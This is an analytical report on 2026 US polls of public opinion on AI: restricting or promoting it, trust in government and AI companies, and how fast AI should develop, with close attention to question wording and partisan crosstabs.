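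One possible explanation is a general distrust of AI that varies from person to person. CBS found that people who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use for military analysis. These three tasks have little in common, which suggests that some people dislike AI in general and so object to whatever use the pollster names. This can explain why the same people object repeatedly, but not why nearly everyone is more comfortable with AI proofreading than with AI diagnosis.

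Pollsters could distinguish between these explanations by asking about the same task with different stakes. If people would let AI proofread a birthday message but not a mortgage contract, doubts about its proofreading skill could hardly be the reason.

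## Do Americans want AI restricted or slowed, and whom do they trust to do it?

In February 2026, half of American adults told CBS News that government policy should restrict AI. In May, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure its appropriate use. About two weeks later, YouGov (2026) found in a poll for The Economist that a similar share thought AI was advancing too quickly. These are three separate opinions rather than a single demand for regulation, and the parties are much further apart on one of them than on the other two.

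| Opinion | Poll | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy should restrict AI | CBS, February 2026 | 50% | 59% | 49% | 45% |
| Policy will not ensure appropriate use | CBS, May 2026 | 67% | 80% | 76% | 47% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | 65% | 71% | 59% | 66% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by 5 points on the speed of AI, by 14 on restricting it and by 33 on whether the government will do its part.

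### Restrict, promote or neither

In February, CBS News asked whether US policy should "generally" be to promote the "use and development of AI", to restrict it, or to "not take a position either way". Half chose "restrict", 18% chose "promote" and 32% chose no position. More people chose "restrict" than "promote" in every group in the crosstabs. The narrowest gap was 16 points, among Black respondents (41% to 25%).

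The question had no "not sure" option, so the 32% probably includes people with no opinion as well as people who wanted the government to stay out, which would leave companies free to carry on as they are. The public split evenly between people who wanted restriction and people who did not ask for it.

In March, CBS News reported that "more continue to feel" that policy should restrict the use of AI than promote it. "Continue" presumably refers to the February wave, when CBS had also asked whether policy should restrict or promote AI. Few readers are likely to have known this, because CBS published the February result only in the toplines, not in its article on that wave. "More" means that more people chose restriction than promotion, not that support for restriction had grown since February or that a majority wanted it. CBS gave the March percentages only in a chart.

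CBS's March summary also mentioned only the "use" of AI, whereas the February question covered "use and development". The February question therefore gave people with different concerns the same answer to choose. One person might want to stop employers from using AI to screen job applicants but have no objection to companies building better models, while another might be happy with today's chatbots but worried about the next generation.

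People who expected fewer jobs were more likely to want AI restricted, and CBS suggested that support for restriction "perhaps naturally follows" from expected job losses. That may be true of individuals, but expected job losses explain little of the difference between groups. In February, 62% of both men and women expected fewer US jobs, but 54% of women and 46% of men wanted restriction. Adults with family incomes above $100,000 were the most pessimistic income group about jobs and the least likely to want restriction (44%, compared with 53% of those below $50,000). They may expect other benefits to make up for the lost jobs. In autumn 2025, CBS News found that 36% of this group thought AI would be good for the economy, compared with 21% of the lowest income group.

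A general preference for restricting AI doesn't reliably predict what people think of a particular rule. Suppose Congress considered a law requiring outside safety tests before a company could release a powerful model. Someone who answered "promote" in the CBS poll could support the law because tests would make AI easier to trust, while someone who answered "restrict" might have been thinking of AI in schools and have no view on safety tests. CBS seems to have come closest to asking about a specific rule in March, when it asked whether the military should use AI for analysis.

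Support is higher when pollsters ask about regulation instead of restriction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed, although only 45% of Republicans had chosen "restrict" in the CBS poll. This could be because many rules, such as a requirement to label AI-generated pictures, regulate AI without holding it back much. Someone who wants only a few more rules than exist now could also answer "too little". But people seem to want more than light rules, since Rutgers University found in August that majorities of both parties favoured strict regulation. The word "restrict" may put off some Republicans who would accept strict rules, though support for such rules could also have grown over those six months.

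Support for promoting AI depends just as much on how the question is asked. In the AP-NORC poll published in October, about half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That is far more than the 18% who chose "promote" in the CBS poll. AP-NORC had people rate each aim separately, so they could call both innovation and human control very important, whereas CBS made them choose.

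Balara (2026) reported in May, in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, that most registered voters in a Fox News poll put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation when asked to weigh the two. In the same poll, 40% called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulations and 37% very urgent. Some of these voters may have wanted looser rules, but the preference for safeguards makes it unlikely that many did.

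### Doubt that the government will act

In May 2026, CBS News asked whether people thought US government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, which measures what they expect rather than what they want. About two-thirds doubted it would, though more of them answered "probably will not" (47%) than "certainly will not" (20%). Another 26% answered "probably will" and 6% "certainly will".

CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) described this scepticism as "fairly widespread", with majorities in every age group and at every education level. The crosstabs support that for age, with doubters ranging from 61% of adults under 30 to 73% of those aged 45 to 64. CBS' description of Republicans as "generally divided" is also fair. They split 52% to 47% in favour of the view that the government will ensure appropriate use, and with about 600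 Republicans in the sample, a 5-point lead could easily be chance. The ideological gap was even wider than the party gap, with 85% of liberals doubting the government compared with 51% of conservatives.

People may doubt the government because they think that officials don't understand AI, that AI companies have too much influence in Washington, that no policy could work, or that the current administration doesn't want to act. Only some of these are reasons to want more regulation. Someone who thinks the government is incompetent might prefer it to leave AI alone.

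The CBS results suggest that many people doubt the government without wanting it to restrict AI. In May, 76% of independents doubted the government, but in February 49% had wanted it to restrict AI. If their views stayed about the same between the two polls, at least 27% of independents doubted the government without wanting restriction. The same subtraction gives at least 17% for the whole public.

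Others doubt the government because they want it to do more. A science teacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders that she was frustrated by President Trump's opposition to regulating AI and expected companies to be allowed to do "whatever they want". She and someone who thinks all regulation is futile could both have answered "certainly will not".

"Appropriate" is also vague. One person could take it to mean that employers don't use AI to cut staff, and another that chatbots don't lean left. An answer of "will not" doesn't show which failure the person expects.

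Republicans are probably more confident partly because a Republican is president. But doubt about the government's role in AI predates the current administration. In an early 2026 poll of registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Fox described that view as largely consistent since 2023, when Joe Biden was president. The total could still have stayed steady while Democrats and Republicans switched positions, as they often do on questions about trust in government when the presidency changes parties.

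Voters don't seem to have a clear alternative in mind. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported little agreement on who should regulate AI. The following autumn, AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so the Democrats had apparently gained little from his unpopularity on it.

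### How fast AI should develop

On September 18, 2026, CBS News ran a headline that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it", and labelled the accompanying video as showing that most Americans held this view. That same week, leaders of companies building the most advanced AI models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

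Other polls support the first half of the headline. In the Economist poll of May 29 to June 1, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, 22% said the pace was about right and 1% said it was too slow. AP-NORC's figures, published in October, were 64%, 27% and 8%. The early 2026 Fox poll of registered voters found 6 in 10 saying "too quickly", 3 in 10 "the right pace" and 6% "too slowly". The Fox and Economist polls came well before September, so a majority already held this view when the executives joined them.

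Clear majorities in both the Economist and AP-NORC polls thought AI was advancing too quickly, but the two results are a little further apart than they seem. About 12% of the Economist sample chose none of the three answers, presumably because they were unsure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one. Among people who chose an answer, about 74% in the Economist poll thought AI was advancing too quickly, 10 points more than in the AP-NORC poll.

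Unsure respondents may also explain why independents appear the least worried about speed in the Economist poll. Among independents, 59% said "too quickly" and 19% said "about right", while more than a fifth gave neither answer. A similar share of Democrats (20%) said "about right", compared with 28% of Republicans. Adults under 45 were also more likely than older adults to say the pace was about right (28% to 18%).

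Someone could think AI is developing too fast but not want the government to slow it down, perhaps because they accept Trump's argument about China or think a slowdown would be impossible to enforce. The argument about China seems to have limited appeal. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said so about keeping AI under human control. Republicans' answers show why polls need to ask about speed and trust separately. About half told CBS that government policy would ensure AI's appropriate use, and two weeks later, two-thirds of Republicans in the Economist poll thought AI was advancing too quickly.

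The second half of CBS's headline, "but not stop it", depends more on how CBS asked the question. If people had to choose one answer from a list that included both slowing and stopping, those who chose "slow" preferred it to stopping but might still accept a complete stop if slowing proved impossible. Those who chose "stop" also wanted AI to develop less quickly, so the headline would exclude them from a group they partly agree with. If CBS asked about slowing and stopping separately, a majority against stopping would better support the headline.

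It also matters whether people could choose to keep the current pace. In AP-NORC's poll, 27% considered the pace about right. If their only options had been speeding up, slowing down and stopping, they would have had no good answer, and some would probably have chosen "slow" as the mildest change. CBS's headline also doesn't specify who would slow AI down. Someone could support a US law, for example, but oppose a treaty with China or an agreement among companies.

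The December 2025 Fox poll shows how much the answer choices can matter. Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that would manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters could not say that the pace was already right, so the result does not necessarily show more support for slowing down than the 64% or 65% who find AI too fast. "Careful" is also an easy word to agree with, and a company could develop AI carefully without slowing down.

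### Trust in AI companies

CBS reported in March 2026 that Americans "don't have much confidence" that AI companies will ensure AI is used appropriately. Two months later, CBS asked a very similar question about government policy and found similar doubts. Without published percentages for the question about companies, it is unclear whether the public trusts companies or the government less.

Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. The question was about businesses in general, so respondents might have been thinking of banks or insurers that use AI rather than companies that develop it. Views of AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, and Gallup found an especially large change among young adults, who became more sceptical of both AI's overall effect and businesses' use of it.

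In May, CBS asked respondents, yes or no, whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes.

| Purpose | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace human workers | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Scientific and medical advances | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% |

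More people said AI companies wanted to replace workers and gain power than said they wanted to make scientific advances, and the 7-point gap is too large to be chance. CBS wrote that big majorities saw the first two as "top motives", but respondents didn't rank the motives. Someone who thought companies cared mainly about curing diseases and only slightly about power would have answered yes to both.

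Republicans said yes most often to scientific and medical advances and least often to replacing workers, so the description doesn't fit them even in that looser sense.

Most people saw several motives. The four percentages add up to 295, so the average respondent said yes to about three of the four. The shares for replacing workers and for making scientific and medical advances add up to 149%, so at least 49% said yes to both. Many Americans evidently think AI companies are pursuing both something useful and something harmful.

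The order of the questions may have raised the figure for replacing workers. CBS had asked about AI's effect on the number of US jobs two questions earlier, so people would already have been thinking about job losses. That can't explain the equally high figure for gaining power, because no earlier question in the published set mentioned it.
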